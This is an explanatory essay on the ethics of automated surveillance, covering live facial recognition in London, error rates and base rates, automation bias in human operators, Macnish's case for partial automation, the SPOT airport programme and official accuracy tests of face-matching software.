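# The ethics of automated surveillance and automation bias in the people who monitor it

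## What is automated surveillance, and what does its operator do?

Automated surveillance uses software to do some or all of the watching that people would otherwise do. The software may search video for a particular face, an unattended bag, or a movement its designers regard as suspicious. When it finds a possible match, it raises an alert, a signal that a person, object or event may need attention. An operator, the person who watches the system's output, usually then decides how to respond.

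Camera networks have long produced more footage than their operators can watch. In Glasgow in 2007, eight operators shared 420 monitors, according to *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Macnish's paper on the ethics of automating closed-circuit television (CCTV). Macnish divides the operators' work into filtering the footage for the little that deserves a closer look and deciding how to respond. In manual surveillance, a person does both. In partial automation, a machine filters and a person decides. In full automation, a machine does both, as when a speed camera reads a number plate and issues a fine without anyone looking.

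Partly automated systems differ in how much they let the operator see. Macnish calls operators "unblinkered" if they receive alerts but can still watch every camera, and "blinkered" if they see only what the machine has flagged. Macnish prefers partial automation to full automation or none, and British police also use it to match faces in the street.

### One alert, step by step

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The Reuters article *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one alert in Victoria, central London, on a Monday in spring. The account fits the 11 May entry in the Metropolitan Police's log of its operations, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That day, the force ran cameras in Victoria and Tottenham at the same time and made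 six arrests across the two sites, as Reuters reported.

Before each deployment, the police compile a watchlist, a set of reference images of the people they seek, mostly photographs from earlier arrests. The Victoria watchlist had 17,498 entries.

The camera then filmed the street, but only part of its view was useful. The College of Policing, which writes national guidance for police in England and Wales, calls this part the "zone of recognition" in its *Terminology* (2022). Faces in this zone are large, sharp and well lit enough to compare. Rain, glare, or a passer-by eating or looking down can spoil the image.

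The software extracted a template from each usable face, a string of numbers representing its features. It had already done the same for the watchlist photographs. Templates are specific to the algorithm that produced them, so a force that changes its algorithm has to regenerate every template from the original pictures.

The software then compared templates and gave each pair a similarity score. The scale runs from 0 to 1, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. A score measures how alike two templates are, so a score of 0.7 does not mean there is a 70 per cent chance that the two images show the same person.

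The software raises an alert only when a score is above a set threshold. The Metropolitan Police set it at 0.64 for every deployment in the 2026 log. In Victoria, the cameras captured an estimated 21,464 faces. If the software compared each of them with each watchlist entry, it scored about 376 million pairs, and three of those produced an alert. When a face matches nothing, the system deletes its biometric data immediately, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry.

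One of the three alerts reached an officer in the control van. The human work, called adjudication, starts here. The operator compares the street image with the watchlist image and helps an engagement officer on the pavement judge whether the match is good. The engagement officer makes the final decision on whether to approach. They have to work quickly because the person is walking away. In *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing asks that the software raise its alert fast enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far, and points out that the human assessment always adds to the delay.

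In Victoria, officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court restrictions on him and that there was no warrant for his arrest. In the log, all three of the day's alerts are marked as true, with one arrest and two cases of "no action". A true alert therefore means that the software found the right person. The officer still has to determine whether there are grounds to arrest that person.

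Police also use facial recognition after an event, which is called retrospective facial recognition. An investigator submits a still image, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. A trained operator checks the results and passes any match to the investigating officer. The operator doesn't have to decide before the person walks away, as with live recognition, but the submitted image is often poor.

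### Detecting behaviour and objects

Software that looks for behaviour compares what happens on camera with a rule or a learned pattern, rather than with a watchlist. Macnish gives the example of a program that raises an alert when someone bends down beside a car for a while, since that person may be breaking in. The person might instead be tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit, and the program will treat all of these alike unless its code distinguishes them.

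Unattended bags pose a similar problem. A bag on a station floor is harmless if its owner has left it with a friend, so the software has to work out who is with whom. Macnish describes a method by the computer scientists Sochman and Hogg that infers this from movement. Their model treats pedestrians as if forces pulled them toward their destinations and companions and pushed them away from obstacles and strangers. The software groups people whose paths resemble those of companions, and it raises no alert when a bag is beside someone in its owner's group.

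These examples date from 2012 or earlier, and newer detectors generally learn their patterns from large sets of example video. The operator's task has changed less. To check a face alert, the operator judges whether two pictures show the same person, which has a definite answer even when it is hard to see. Behaviour alerts often require the operator to guess a stranger's intention from a few seconds of video.

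### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is an alert about someone who is not a target, and a false negative is a target the system misses. Whether a result counts as either depends on what the system is for. Macnish imagines airport security that picks out a known terrorist who is flying to visit his mother. If the system exists to find any terrorist, it has worked. If it exists to find people about to destroy an aircraft, he is a welcome false positive.

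In face matching, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Two pictures of the same person never score a perfect 1, because light, angle, age and expression differ, and the score may be quite low. Two strangers who look alike may score quite high. These ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold rejects more lookalikes but also misses more real targets whose pictures came out badly, and lowering it does the opposite.

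Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that 20,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Alerts about targets | False negatives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.65 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 20% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the people the system watches. Here the base rate is ten in 20,000, or 0.05 per cent. When targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else can produce more false alerts than true ones. At the lowest threshold in the table, the software wrongly flags only one passer-by in 500, but four in five of its alerts are wrong.

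A better algorithm can reduce both errors because it pushes the two ranges of scores further apart, whereas moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The College of Policing warns forces against chasing the highest possible rate of true recognitions, since there may be too many false alerts to manage. It suggests that in most settings false alerts should affect no more than one passer-by in 1,000, and leaves each force to decide what is acceptable for its purpose. That decision affects who is harmed, because false positives can lead police to stop innocent people, and false negatives can leave someone the system missed free to hurt others.

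Police can discover a false positive by checking the alert, but a false negative produces no alert to check. To estimate how often the software misses someone, a force has to put its own officers or staff on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the software finds. The Metropolitan Police's log has columns for true and false alerts but none for missed matches.

### The operator's own errors

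Operators can also make errors of their own, and researchers who study how people work with machines have named the main kinds.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, an operator who has seen months of accurate alerts and is also answering the radio might only glance at each new pair of faces before passing it on. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as the radio does here.

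Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, an operator may doubt that two faces match but accept the match because the software scored it far above the threshold.

These habits can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a man on the operator's screen tries one car door after another, but the detection software gives no alert and the operator does nothing. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong alert or advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the software wrongly matches a passer-by to a wanted man, and the operator sends an officer to stop the passer-by even though the watchlist photograph shows a scar he plainly lacks.

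A machine's false negative counts as an omission error only if the operator could have noticed what the machine missed. An operator with an unrestricted view of a car park might notice, but one with a watchlist of 17,498 strangers has almost no chance, because nobody can remember that many faces. In live face matching, the human check therefore protects people from false positives but does almost nothing about false negatives.

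### How widely police use these systems in 2026

Reuters describes Britain as one of Europe's leading adopters of live facial recognition in policing. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026, according to POST, and the government plans to extend it to all of them with 40 new camera vans. The systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024. The Metropolitan Police estimates that it scanned a similar number in London alone between 6 January and 16 October 2026, and its log lists nearly 300 deployments over that period. Police also routinely use retrospective matching, with more than 25,000 searches of the national police database every month, according to the Home Office.

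Where operators work is also changing. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture instead of vans. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the force will bring such cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and that some officers will monitor them remotely while others make the stops on the street.

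### Human review as the safeguard

Human review is a person's check of an automated result before anyone acts on it. The Home Office cites it when explaining how it keeps facial recognition fair. Its factsheet states that the technology "is not automated decision making" because police officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, also recommended in 2020 that people make the decisions, as POST notes.

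The operator's check matters morally because it is a large part of the reason an innocent passer-by should accept the scan. If the machine is wrong about her, the operator should notice before the mistake does her much harm. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen protects her no better than full automation would, while making it look as though someone had considered her case. Training also affects how well operators check, and the UK's data protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police was not refreshing its training for live facial recognition, as Biometric Update reported in *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

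Careless checking is hard to detect from outside because, when nearly every alert is correct, careful and careless operators approve almost the same alerts. The difference shows only when the machine is wrong. The Metropolitan Police's log lists 17 false alerts up to 16 October 2026, all in the column headed "confirmed". The College of Policing calls a false alert confirmed if it comes to light after an officer has engaged with the person. If the force uses the word in that sense, the comparison of images stopped none of the 17. The moral case for keeping a person in the system therefore depends partly on how often, and under what conditions, operators catch the machine's errors.

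## Should a person watch, a machine, or both?

In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish asks whether manual, fully automated or partly automated surveillance works best before turning to privacy and to the distance between operators and the people on their screens. He puts efficacy first for a moral reason, which he takes from the just war tradition, a long-standing body of thought about when war is permissible. In that tradition, a state may not start a war that has no chance of success. Macnish similarly argues that surveillance is gratuitous if it cannot achieve its purpose, and pernicious if it also harms people, for instance by invading their privacy.

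This rule sets a minimum, so a system that meets it may still be wrong. In a later paper, *Just Surveillance?*, Macnish lists nine principles and argues that together they are necessary and sufficient to justify an act of surveillance. Macnish answered published replies to that paper in *Response* (2014). One critic, Gary Marx, pointed out in *Toward an Imperial System of Surveillance Ethics* that even a good goal leaves the choice of tools open. Police looking for drugs could use informers, cameras, dogs, searches or urine tests, and they need criteria for choosing among them. The same point applies to the 2012 argument, which covers three ways of running cameras but not whether cameras are the right tool, so partial automation could be the best of the three and still be unjustified on a particular street.

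### What operators watched in three control rooms

Macnish argues that manual surveillance fails partly because people cannot take in everything the cameras show. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong report in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* that a system of 20 cameras running day and night produces about 43 million frames a day. In 2011, one employee in Worcester was watching up to 100 monitors. Even an attentive operator can miss an odd event while concentrating on another part of the same picture, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Operators can also miss a large change that happens during a blink or while the camera pans, which is called change blindness. They also get bored, because little happens on most screens for most of the day.

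Operators therefore have to choose whom to watch, and Norris and Armstrong studied how they do it. Between May 1995 and April 1996, the researchers shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours. They recorded all 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator followed a person or group for more than a minute, or someone outside the system, such as a police officer, had asked for the surveillance. In 711 of them, the notes gave the main person's age, race, sex and appearance.

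Men were 93 per cent of the people operators targeted. Teenagers were 39 per cent, although they made up less than 20 per cent of the population. Operators targeted black people at between one and a half and two and a half times the rate expected from their share of the population.

The researchers also classified the reason for each surveillance. Crime accounted for 30 per cent and disorder for 22 per cent, but the largest category, at 36 per cent, was "no obvious reason", which meant the person was not behaving suspiciously and was not a known offender. Operators had no obvious reason for watching 65 per cent of the teenagers they targeted, compared with 21 per cent of the people over 30. The figure was 68 per cent for black people and 35 per cent for white people.

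Macnish reports some of this differently. He says that teenagers made up 65 per cent of all the people watched for no obvious reason, that the operators recorded the reasons, and that teenagers were under 15 per cent of the population. The other figures in Norris and Armstrong's paper imply that teenagers were more than half of the people watched for no obvious reason, so his point still holds with the corrected statistic.

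The 888 surveillances led to only 45 police deployments and to arrests in 12 incidents, seven of them involving fights, according to Norris and Armstrong in *The suspicious eye*. Teenagers were 18 per cent of the people arrested and black people 9 per cent, well below their shares of the surveillance. With so few arrests, though, those percentages represent about two people and one person. Macnish adds that police often let teenagers off with a warning. The low overall arrest rate, fewer than one per 70 surveillances, is firmer evidence of inefficiency than the breakdown by age or race.

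Some of the bias came from instructions. In one control room, a police officer told the operators to make black youths their priority. In another, the police liaison officer said the cameras were not for catching traffic offenders or people who had not paid their vehicle tax, because catching them would spoil the "feel-good" effect on shoppers. Norris and Armstrong note that this policy spared older and richer offenders. Replacing the operators with software would not have fixed either problem if the software followed the same instructions.

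Macnish himself doubts how much the study can show about operators today. It was 15 years old when he wrote, and it covered only three control rooms, which monitored public streets, although businesses ran most British cameras. Operators may have become more professional since. The sample was small even for its time. Painter and Tilley cite estimates of 79 town-centre schemes in 1994 and at least 440 a few years later. Macnish also calls the study the only data available, but a University of Hull page on CCTV operators (2020) cites further control-room research by McCahill in 2002 and Goold in 2004. According to the same page, criminologists had still done no empirical research on newer "intelligent" cameras.

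These doubts create a difficulty for Macnish, who relies on the study when he argues against manual surveillance but discounts it when he argues for keeping an operator in a partly automated system. If the study is too old and too small to count against that operator, it is also weak evidence against manual surveillance. His point about overload still holds, because it depends only on the number of screens and the number of people watching them.

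### When does watching a group wrong the innocent?

Macnish imagines four cities to work out what is wrong with choosing targets by age. Each has 10,000 people, including 2,000 teenagers, and points its cameras only at teenagers. He assumes that the cameras catch every shoplifter they are aimed at, and that catching shoplifters justifies using them.

| City | Shoplifters | Innocent teenagers under suspicion | Shoplifters missed |
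|---|---|---|---|
| Cleptopolis I | 5,000, including every teenager | 0 | 3,000 |
| Cleptopolis II | 2,001, including every teenager | 0 | 1 |
| Diebesstadt I | 1,100, all teenagers | 900 | 0 |
| Diebesstadt II | 1,999, all teenagers | 1 | 0 |

In both versions of Cleptopolis, every teenager steals, so the cameras put no innocent teenager under suspicion. The policy may still be ineffective, and in Cleptopolis I it misses most of the thieves. In Diebesstadt, the cameras miss no thieves, but innocent teenagers come under suspicion because of what others their age have done. Macnish doesn't settle whether it would be acceptable to do this to the one innocent teenager in Diebesstadt II. The answer depends on how her right not to be harassed weighs against everyone else's interest in stopping theft.

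In real towns, profiling a group both misses offenders outside it and puts innocent members under suspicion. Suppose 200 of a town's 2,000 teenagers steal, and so do 300 adults. Cameras aimed only at teenagers would miss 300 of the 500 thieves and put 1,800 innocent people under suspicion. Macnish concludes that group profiling is wrong unless a significant majority of the group deserve surveillance, the benefits are worth the harm, and the surveillance is effective and warranted. Few groups defined by age, race or religion could meet even the first condition.

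Profiling can also appear to confirm itself. Operators who watch teenagers catch teenage thieves, the arrest figures then show that thieves tend to be teenagers, and the figures seem to justify watching teenagers more closely. Norris and Armstrong make the same objection to the defence that operators merely follow the crime statistics, because earlier police decisions about whom to suspect helped produce those statistics. The marked differences by race and class in the official figures disappear when researchers ask young people about their own offending.

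Macnish thinks the early stages of filtering do people comparatively little harm, and that the harm rises sharply when someone takes them aside for an interview. Norris and Armstrong see harm even before an officer stops anyone. They ask the reader to imagine two youths who have done nothing wrong, walking into a city centre and noticing one camera after another turning to follow them. The youths learn that someone regards them as a threat. Software scanning the picture from a fixed camera would give no such sign, so automation could spare them that knowledge while leaving them under the same suspicion.

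Profiling people by their behaviour seems fairer, since anyone can avoid behaving suspiciously, but suspicious behaviour is hard to define. Operators in the study believed they could recognise a troublemaker by his walk, but they described that walk both as straight-backed with the head up and as shuffling with the head down. They also targeted people who ran or loitered, although this rarely led them to a crime, and people who looked lost or turned back the way they had come. SPOT, a US programme in which airport officers looked for signs of fear or deception, relied on similar judgements.

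Behaviour can also stand in for group membership. Macnish gives the example of teenagers standing outside a McDonald's with their hoods up, which many adults find threatening even though the teenagers don't intend it that way. If every member of a religious group visits a certain building on a certain day, software that looks for that visit is in effect profiling the group.

### Prejudice in the software

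Macnish accepts that full automation can avoid human prejudice with some machines, but not all. The argument is a response to Emrys Westacott, who observed that traffic police may treat drivers differently because of their race, sex, class or manner, whereas a speed camera is unaffected by any of these. A speed camera measures speed and compares it with the legal limit. But for software that looks for suspicious people, someone has to decide what suspicious people look like, and that person may be as prejudiced as any operator.

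An unprejudiced programmer may also work from biased data. Suppose the operators in Cleptopolis I have mostly filmed teenagers, and a programmer uses their recordings to work out how shoplifters behave. The resulting software finds teenage shoplifters. It catches 40 per cent of the city's thieves and misses the other 3,000, but it seems successful because nobody has a record of those it missed.

Macnish's other example is the software for unattended bags, which uses people's movements to work out who is with whom. But pedestrians average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and Germans and Indians differ in how much personal space they want in a dense crowd. If the programmers based their settings on Western pedestrians, the software might fail to identify two travellers from elsewhere as being together. It would then raise an alert when one left a bag with the other, and a disproportionate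 number of non-Westerners would come under suspicion.

Macnish presents this as a risk and does not claim that it had happened. The software came from SUBITO, a European Union project that also funded his research. In *The Future of Video Analytics for Surveillance and Its Ethical Implications*, Adams and Ferryman describe an outdoor trial in which people acted out scenes with abandoned bags. The system responded correctly in all but one scene, where it wrongly grouped two people together, the reverse of the error that worried Macnish.

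An operator's prejudice affects only the people that operator watches, while prejudice in software affects everyone the system watches. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call these "retail bias" and "wholesale bias". They imagine a prejudiced caseworker who handles 12 cases a day for 250 days a year, which affects 3,000 people. If 300 caseworkers have to use software with the same prejudice, it could affect 900,000. People may be able to avoid a caseworker they distrust, but they can't avoid software that every caseworker has to use.

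The comparison is a little unfair to software because it sets one caseworker against a whole organisation. Three hundred caseworkers who shared a prejudice would also affect 900,000 people, and the instruction to prioritise black youths shows how a whole control room can come to share one. Still, people usually differ at least somewhat, and a shared program removes those differences.

Macnish thinks unintended prejudice in software is less insulting than prejudice a person holds. He also suggests that the software's prejudice may be easier to correct, since programmers can change the code once and send the change to every site overnight, whereas operators have to be retrained one by one.

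The difficulty of the correction depends on how the software works. If the bag detector contains a range of walking speeds, a programmer can widen the range. Software that has learned its patterns from millions of pictures has no such setting to edit. In 2015, Google Photos labelled some black people as gorillas. Adensamer and Klausner write that three years later Google had apparently not fixed the underlying fault and had instead blocked labels such as "gorilla". People also have to discover a prejudice before they can correct it. Google's users could see the insulting labels, but nobody would notice the shoplifters missed in Cleptopolis.

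### A machine to filter and a person to judge

Macnish argues that partial automation gives the computer and the operator the work each does best. The computer can watch continuously without fatigue, and the operator is better at judging what people intend. Because the computer does the first filtering, the operator has less need to rely on stereotypes, and the computer may detect things the operator would have missed.

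The notes from the control rooms give some support to this division of labour, though a second look only helps if the operator is willing to change his mind. One afternoon, an operator zoomed in on a black man in his twenties who was crouching by a bicycle rack, and looked for signs of theft. The man took a rear lamp out of his pocket, fitted it and rode away on what was obviously his own bicycle. The operator had chosen his target badly, but the closer look cleared the man within four minutes. Another operator followed four boys aged between 10 and 12 into a toy shop and out again. He didn't see them steal anything, but he still told his colleague that they were "definitely up to no good".

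If operators check alerts effectively, more false alerts are acceptable at the first stage. An alert that an operator dismisses harms the person on the screen far less than a stop or an arrest, so Macnish would accept extra false positives at that stage where this prevents false negatives. Police and other specialists consulted for *MULTI-CASE* (2024), a design for software that helps investigators search evidence, took a similar view. For many tasks, they wanted fewer missed leads when a person would review the results, and fewer false matches when the software would act alone.

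The consequences of approving an alert also matter. Macnish contrasts an operator whose approval sends an officer to talk to someone with one whose approval fires a remote-controlled gun. A mistake by the first operator causes an inconvenience that the officer may correct within minutes.

Macnish counts a system as partly automated only if a person intervenes while events are happening, so auditing the results afterwards doesn't qualify. That definition leaves out an arrangement that is sometimes good enough, in which the machine acts and a person reviews the decision on appeal. The case for having a person check beforehand is much stronger for street stops than for speeding fines, because an authority can refund a wrongly issued fine but cannot undo a wrongful stop.

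### Blinkered or unblinkered?

The next choice is how much the operator should see. An unblinkered operator, who can watch every camera, may spot things that the software cannot recognise. In 2012, the software recognised very few kinds of behaviour, and Macnish thought this was a good reason to leave operators unblinkered for the time being. He expected the blinkered arrangement to usually become more efficient as software improved, because operators would no longer do work the computer could do. He allowed for exceptions. For example, a machine that sniffs luggage for explosives might raise so few false alerts that an operator could easily handle them without further filtering.

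Macnish favours blinkering as a guard against prejudice, because a blinkered operator cannot start following a boy for wearing a baseball cap. The operator can still dismiss a good alert for a bad reason, and Macnish imagines one who ignores a middle-aged shoplifter because "only teenagers do that sort of thing".

Macnish also hopes that operators will notice when the software is prejudiced and report it. Blinkered operators are badly placed to do this. They can see that the software keeps flagging innocent teenagers, but not the adults it never flags. In Cleptopolis I, a blinkered operator could check every alert, find them all correct, and have no reason to suspect that 3,000 thieves were going unnoticed.

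Blinkering also limits voyeurism. Macnish describes an operator called John who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. If he had been standing in the street, she could have seen him and stayed away. Norris and Armstrong found that 10 per cent of targeted surveillances of women were voyeuristic, outnumbering those meant to protect women by five to one. Women were only 7 per cent of the main targets, so the counts are small, at about five voyeuristic surveillances and one protective. But the practice was open enough that staff in one control room compiled a tape of sexual encounters in a car park and replayed it for colleagues who had missed them. An unblinkered operator can still watch people this way, and may do so more if he trusts the software to deal with real threats. Blinkering mostly prevents this, though whether the machine's own viewing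 invades privacy is a separate question.

It is harder to judge whether the operator's distance from the scene helps or harms. An operator in a control room is in no danger, so he can think more calmly than an officer facing a violent person, and he can ask for advice. But he also knows less, because he can neither hear the people on the street nor ask them anything. Norris and Armstrong call him "both deaf and dumb". He may hold false beliefs about an ethnic group for years without meeting anyone who would challenge them.

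Automation increases this distance and leaves less discretion to treat a case on its merits. Macnish gives the example of the London Underground, which he describes as having gone cashless. A homeless person without a bank card may be unable to get a travel card, and cannot explain the problem to a ticket gate. Someone may also have to behave suspiciously to get a blinkered operator's attention. Less discretion reduces both prejudiced and sympathetic decisions.

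An operator with a full view may use discretion badly or not at all. In one control room, operators and police officers spent 25 minutes watching a couple argue in the street. They saw the man hit the woman, and they booed and cheered as the argument went on. They sent nobody to help, although lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs had led to arrests.

Macnish concludes that blinkering operators would generally be better in a perfect world. But he thinks the software of 2012 would miss too much, so most operators should remain unblinkered for now. He accepts that the answer will vary from place to place.

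### Where the argument rests on assumptions

Macnish's preference for blinkering depends on whether "concerns relating to distance cancel each other out". He says the good effects of distance do counterbalance the bad ones, but the main good effect he names is the reduced scope for prejudice. He has already credited blinkering with that under the heading of prejudice, so he counts it twice.

The good and bad effects of distance also fall on different people. A black teenager benefits when an operator can no longer follow him on a whim, but that does not compensate a woman who needs help when no operator can see her. If the effects do not cancel out, the privacy that blinkering protects has to be weighed against the help and understanding it takes away. The right balance could reasonably differ between a shopping street and a station where people are sometimes attacked at night.

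He preferred unblinkered operators because the software was weak, so his own reasoning supports blinkering them where the software has become good enough. Live facial recognition already comes close to blinkering, since the operator in the van judges only the pairs of faces that the software presents. This operator does little except check alerts, and may do it carelessly.

Macnish acknowledges that partial automation introduces complacency, a problem that neither manual nor fully automated surveillance has. An unblinkered operator may stop looking for threats the software doesn't recognise, and a blinkered one may approve everything. He expects training, supervision and, in certain cases, tolerance of some false alerts to reduce complacency, but he gives no evidence that they would. He also claims that partial automation would be preferable even if its flaws could not be resolved.

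That last claim doesn't follow. Suppose the software raises 12 alerts, of which nine are right and three are wrong. Under full automation, police stop all 12 people, three of them innocent. If an operator catches two of the three mistakes, police stop only one innocent person. If he approves every alert, they still stop all three, and the police gain nothing for his salary. If he approves the three mistakes and also rejects one of the correct alerts, the mixed system does worse than the machine alone. Macnish's conclusion therefore depends on operators catching enough of the machine's mistakes to outweigh the ones they add.

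In a review of Macnish's later work on surveillance, O'Hara observed that Macnish usually asks whether the harm to the people watched can be justified and says less about the duties of those who watch. The 2012 paper similarly presents complacency mainly as a loss of efficiency, but an operator who approves a stop without looking also fails in a duty to the person stopped.

Others have relied on the same untested assumption. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they were based on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of Finns' views on mistakes in automated traveller screening, assumed that the human check always clears innocent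 passengers, because no information about its accuracy was available.

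## How accurate is automated watching, and on whom do its errors fall?

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the other people. It raises nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 8 per cent. If it wrongly matches only one in 10,000, it raises about ten false alerts and its precision rises to about 47 per cent.

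The base rate has the largest effect on the result because the software checks 9,999 other people for every target, and it could wrongly flag any of them.

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of targets who set off an alert) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of everyone else who does):

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When targets are rare, most alerts are correct only if *f* is smaller than *b* times *d*. With one target in 10,000 people and 90 per cent detection, the software must wrongly match fewer than about one person in 11,000. Better detection hardly improves precision, which would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent if the software in the first example found all ten targets. If the police instead moved the same camera to a street where 100 of the 100,000 people were targets, precision would rise from 8 to 47 per cent.

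A good test result can therefore mislead. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the best-known tests of face-matching algorithms. The 16 leading algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of targets at a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, according to Policing Insight. On the street in the example, that rate would produce about 300 false alerts for ten correct ones. Police therefore need a much stricter threshold on the street, which makes them miss more targets.

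### SPOT and its vague target

The US airport programme SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) was a filter of this kind that used human officers instead of software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained about 3,000 officers to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT in 2010. *Unblinking Eyes* gives the audit's figures for May 2004 to August 2008.

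| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 2 billion | |
| Screened further | 151,943 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Interviewed | 14,104 | 9.3% |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 7.7% |

None of the arrests was for terrorism. Of the people arrested, 39 per cent were in the country illegally, 19 per cent had outstanding warrants and 16 per cent had fraudulent or suspect documents. GAO believed that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, and the officers caught none of them.

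Macnish argues that whether SPOT failed, as journalists and politicians said, depends on what it was for. The TSA described its target as people who "may pose a potential security risk", which could mean terrorists about to attack an aircraft, any terrorist who happened to be flying, or criminals in general. About one interview in 13 was justified if any arrest counts as a success, but all 14,104 were false positives if only terrorists count. Macnish adds that a terrorist who is not planning an attack that day may have no reason to look afraid, so a programme that watches for fear could hardly be expected to find him.

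Suspected plotters were too rare for SPOT to have succeeded on the strictest definition. Even if the officers had picked them out on all 23 occasions, those cases would have made up about one in 6,600 of the passengers selected for further screening.

Arrest totals cannot show whether watching behaviour works, because officers who stop thousands of people at random will also find some with warrants or false papers. SPOT, the TSA's behaviour-detection programme, needed a comparison with random selection, but Security Magazine's *Airport Security Units Missed Terrorists* (2010) reported that it had none. GAO found that the TSA also lacked measures of progress toward SPOT's goals.

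In April 2011, a study by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, concluded that SPOT "was more effective than random" selection, according to Defense Daily. In *Aviation Security* (2013), GAO's auditors judged that the study had used unreliable data, and they recommended that the TSA limit funding for behaviour detection until it had evidence that the method worked. They also reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies from 60 years, which found that people detect deception from behaviour at chance or slightly better. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs they looked for were subjective. The TSA agreed and said it was working on better definitions. DHS rejected the funding recommendation, partly because it disputed the auditors' analysis, but GAO stood by it.

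People who fear officials for any reason are often nervous around them. The Intercept (2015) obtained SPOT records from one airport and spoke to former officers. One said that undocumented immigrants often show clear signs of nervousness, and that this was "why we started rounding up all the Mexicans". The records are a small sample, but they fit the national arrest figures, in which immigration cases were the largest group.

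### What official tests of live face matching found

Tests of face matching have a great advantage over tests of SPOT because the testers know who everyone is. The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL's) *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) assessed the software that Essex Police use. NPL had 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walk past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most made ten passes. NPL later ran the video through the Corsight software against about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. It added the volunteers' own pictures to these photographs to measure detection. It left them out to measure false positives, because any alert about a volunteer would then be wrong.

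| Threshold | Targets detected | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The false-positive rates in the table are for a list of 180,000 faces. A shorter list contains fewer lookalikes for each passer-by, and NPL expects the rate to fall in proportion, so a list of 18,000 should produce a tenth as many false alerts. At a threshold of 55, that would be about one false alert for every 5,700 people. The rate also differed by age at a threshold of 50, where it was 1.77 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and zero for those aged 12 to 20 and those over 41.

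NPL judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above because the differences between groups there were not statistically significant. But at 55, the whole test produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, none of them white. With so few cases, a statistical test could detect only a very large difference. At a threshold of 40, which produced many more false alerts, the rate was 10.2 per cent for Black women and 0.2 per cent for white women, a significant difference. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people a disparity can harm, but it also makes the disparity harder to measure.

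NPL's standard of fairness depends partly on how often the harm occurs. At a threshold of 50, it considered the software inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000 and equitable with a watchlist of 1,800. Black women are at the same disadvantage relative to everyone else in both cases. But about one Black woman in 375 would set off a false alert with the longer list, which exceeds the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000, compared with about one in 3,700 with the shorter list. A police force that cares mainly about how many innocent people are stopped can accept this reasoning, but it may not satisfy a Black woman who asks why she is more likely than others to be stopped.

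Missed targets followed a different pattern. At a threshold of 55, the software missed about 6 per cent of Black men and 14 per cent of white men. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test conditions may explain part of it. Detection rates ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the higher rate.

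### The same software on a street in Chelmsford

A University of Cambridge team also tested the software for Essex Police by sending 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported that, at a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist. The figure in the NPL test was 89 per cent.

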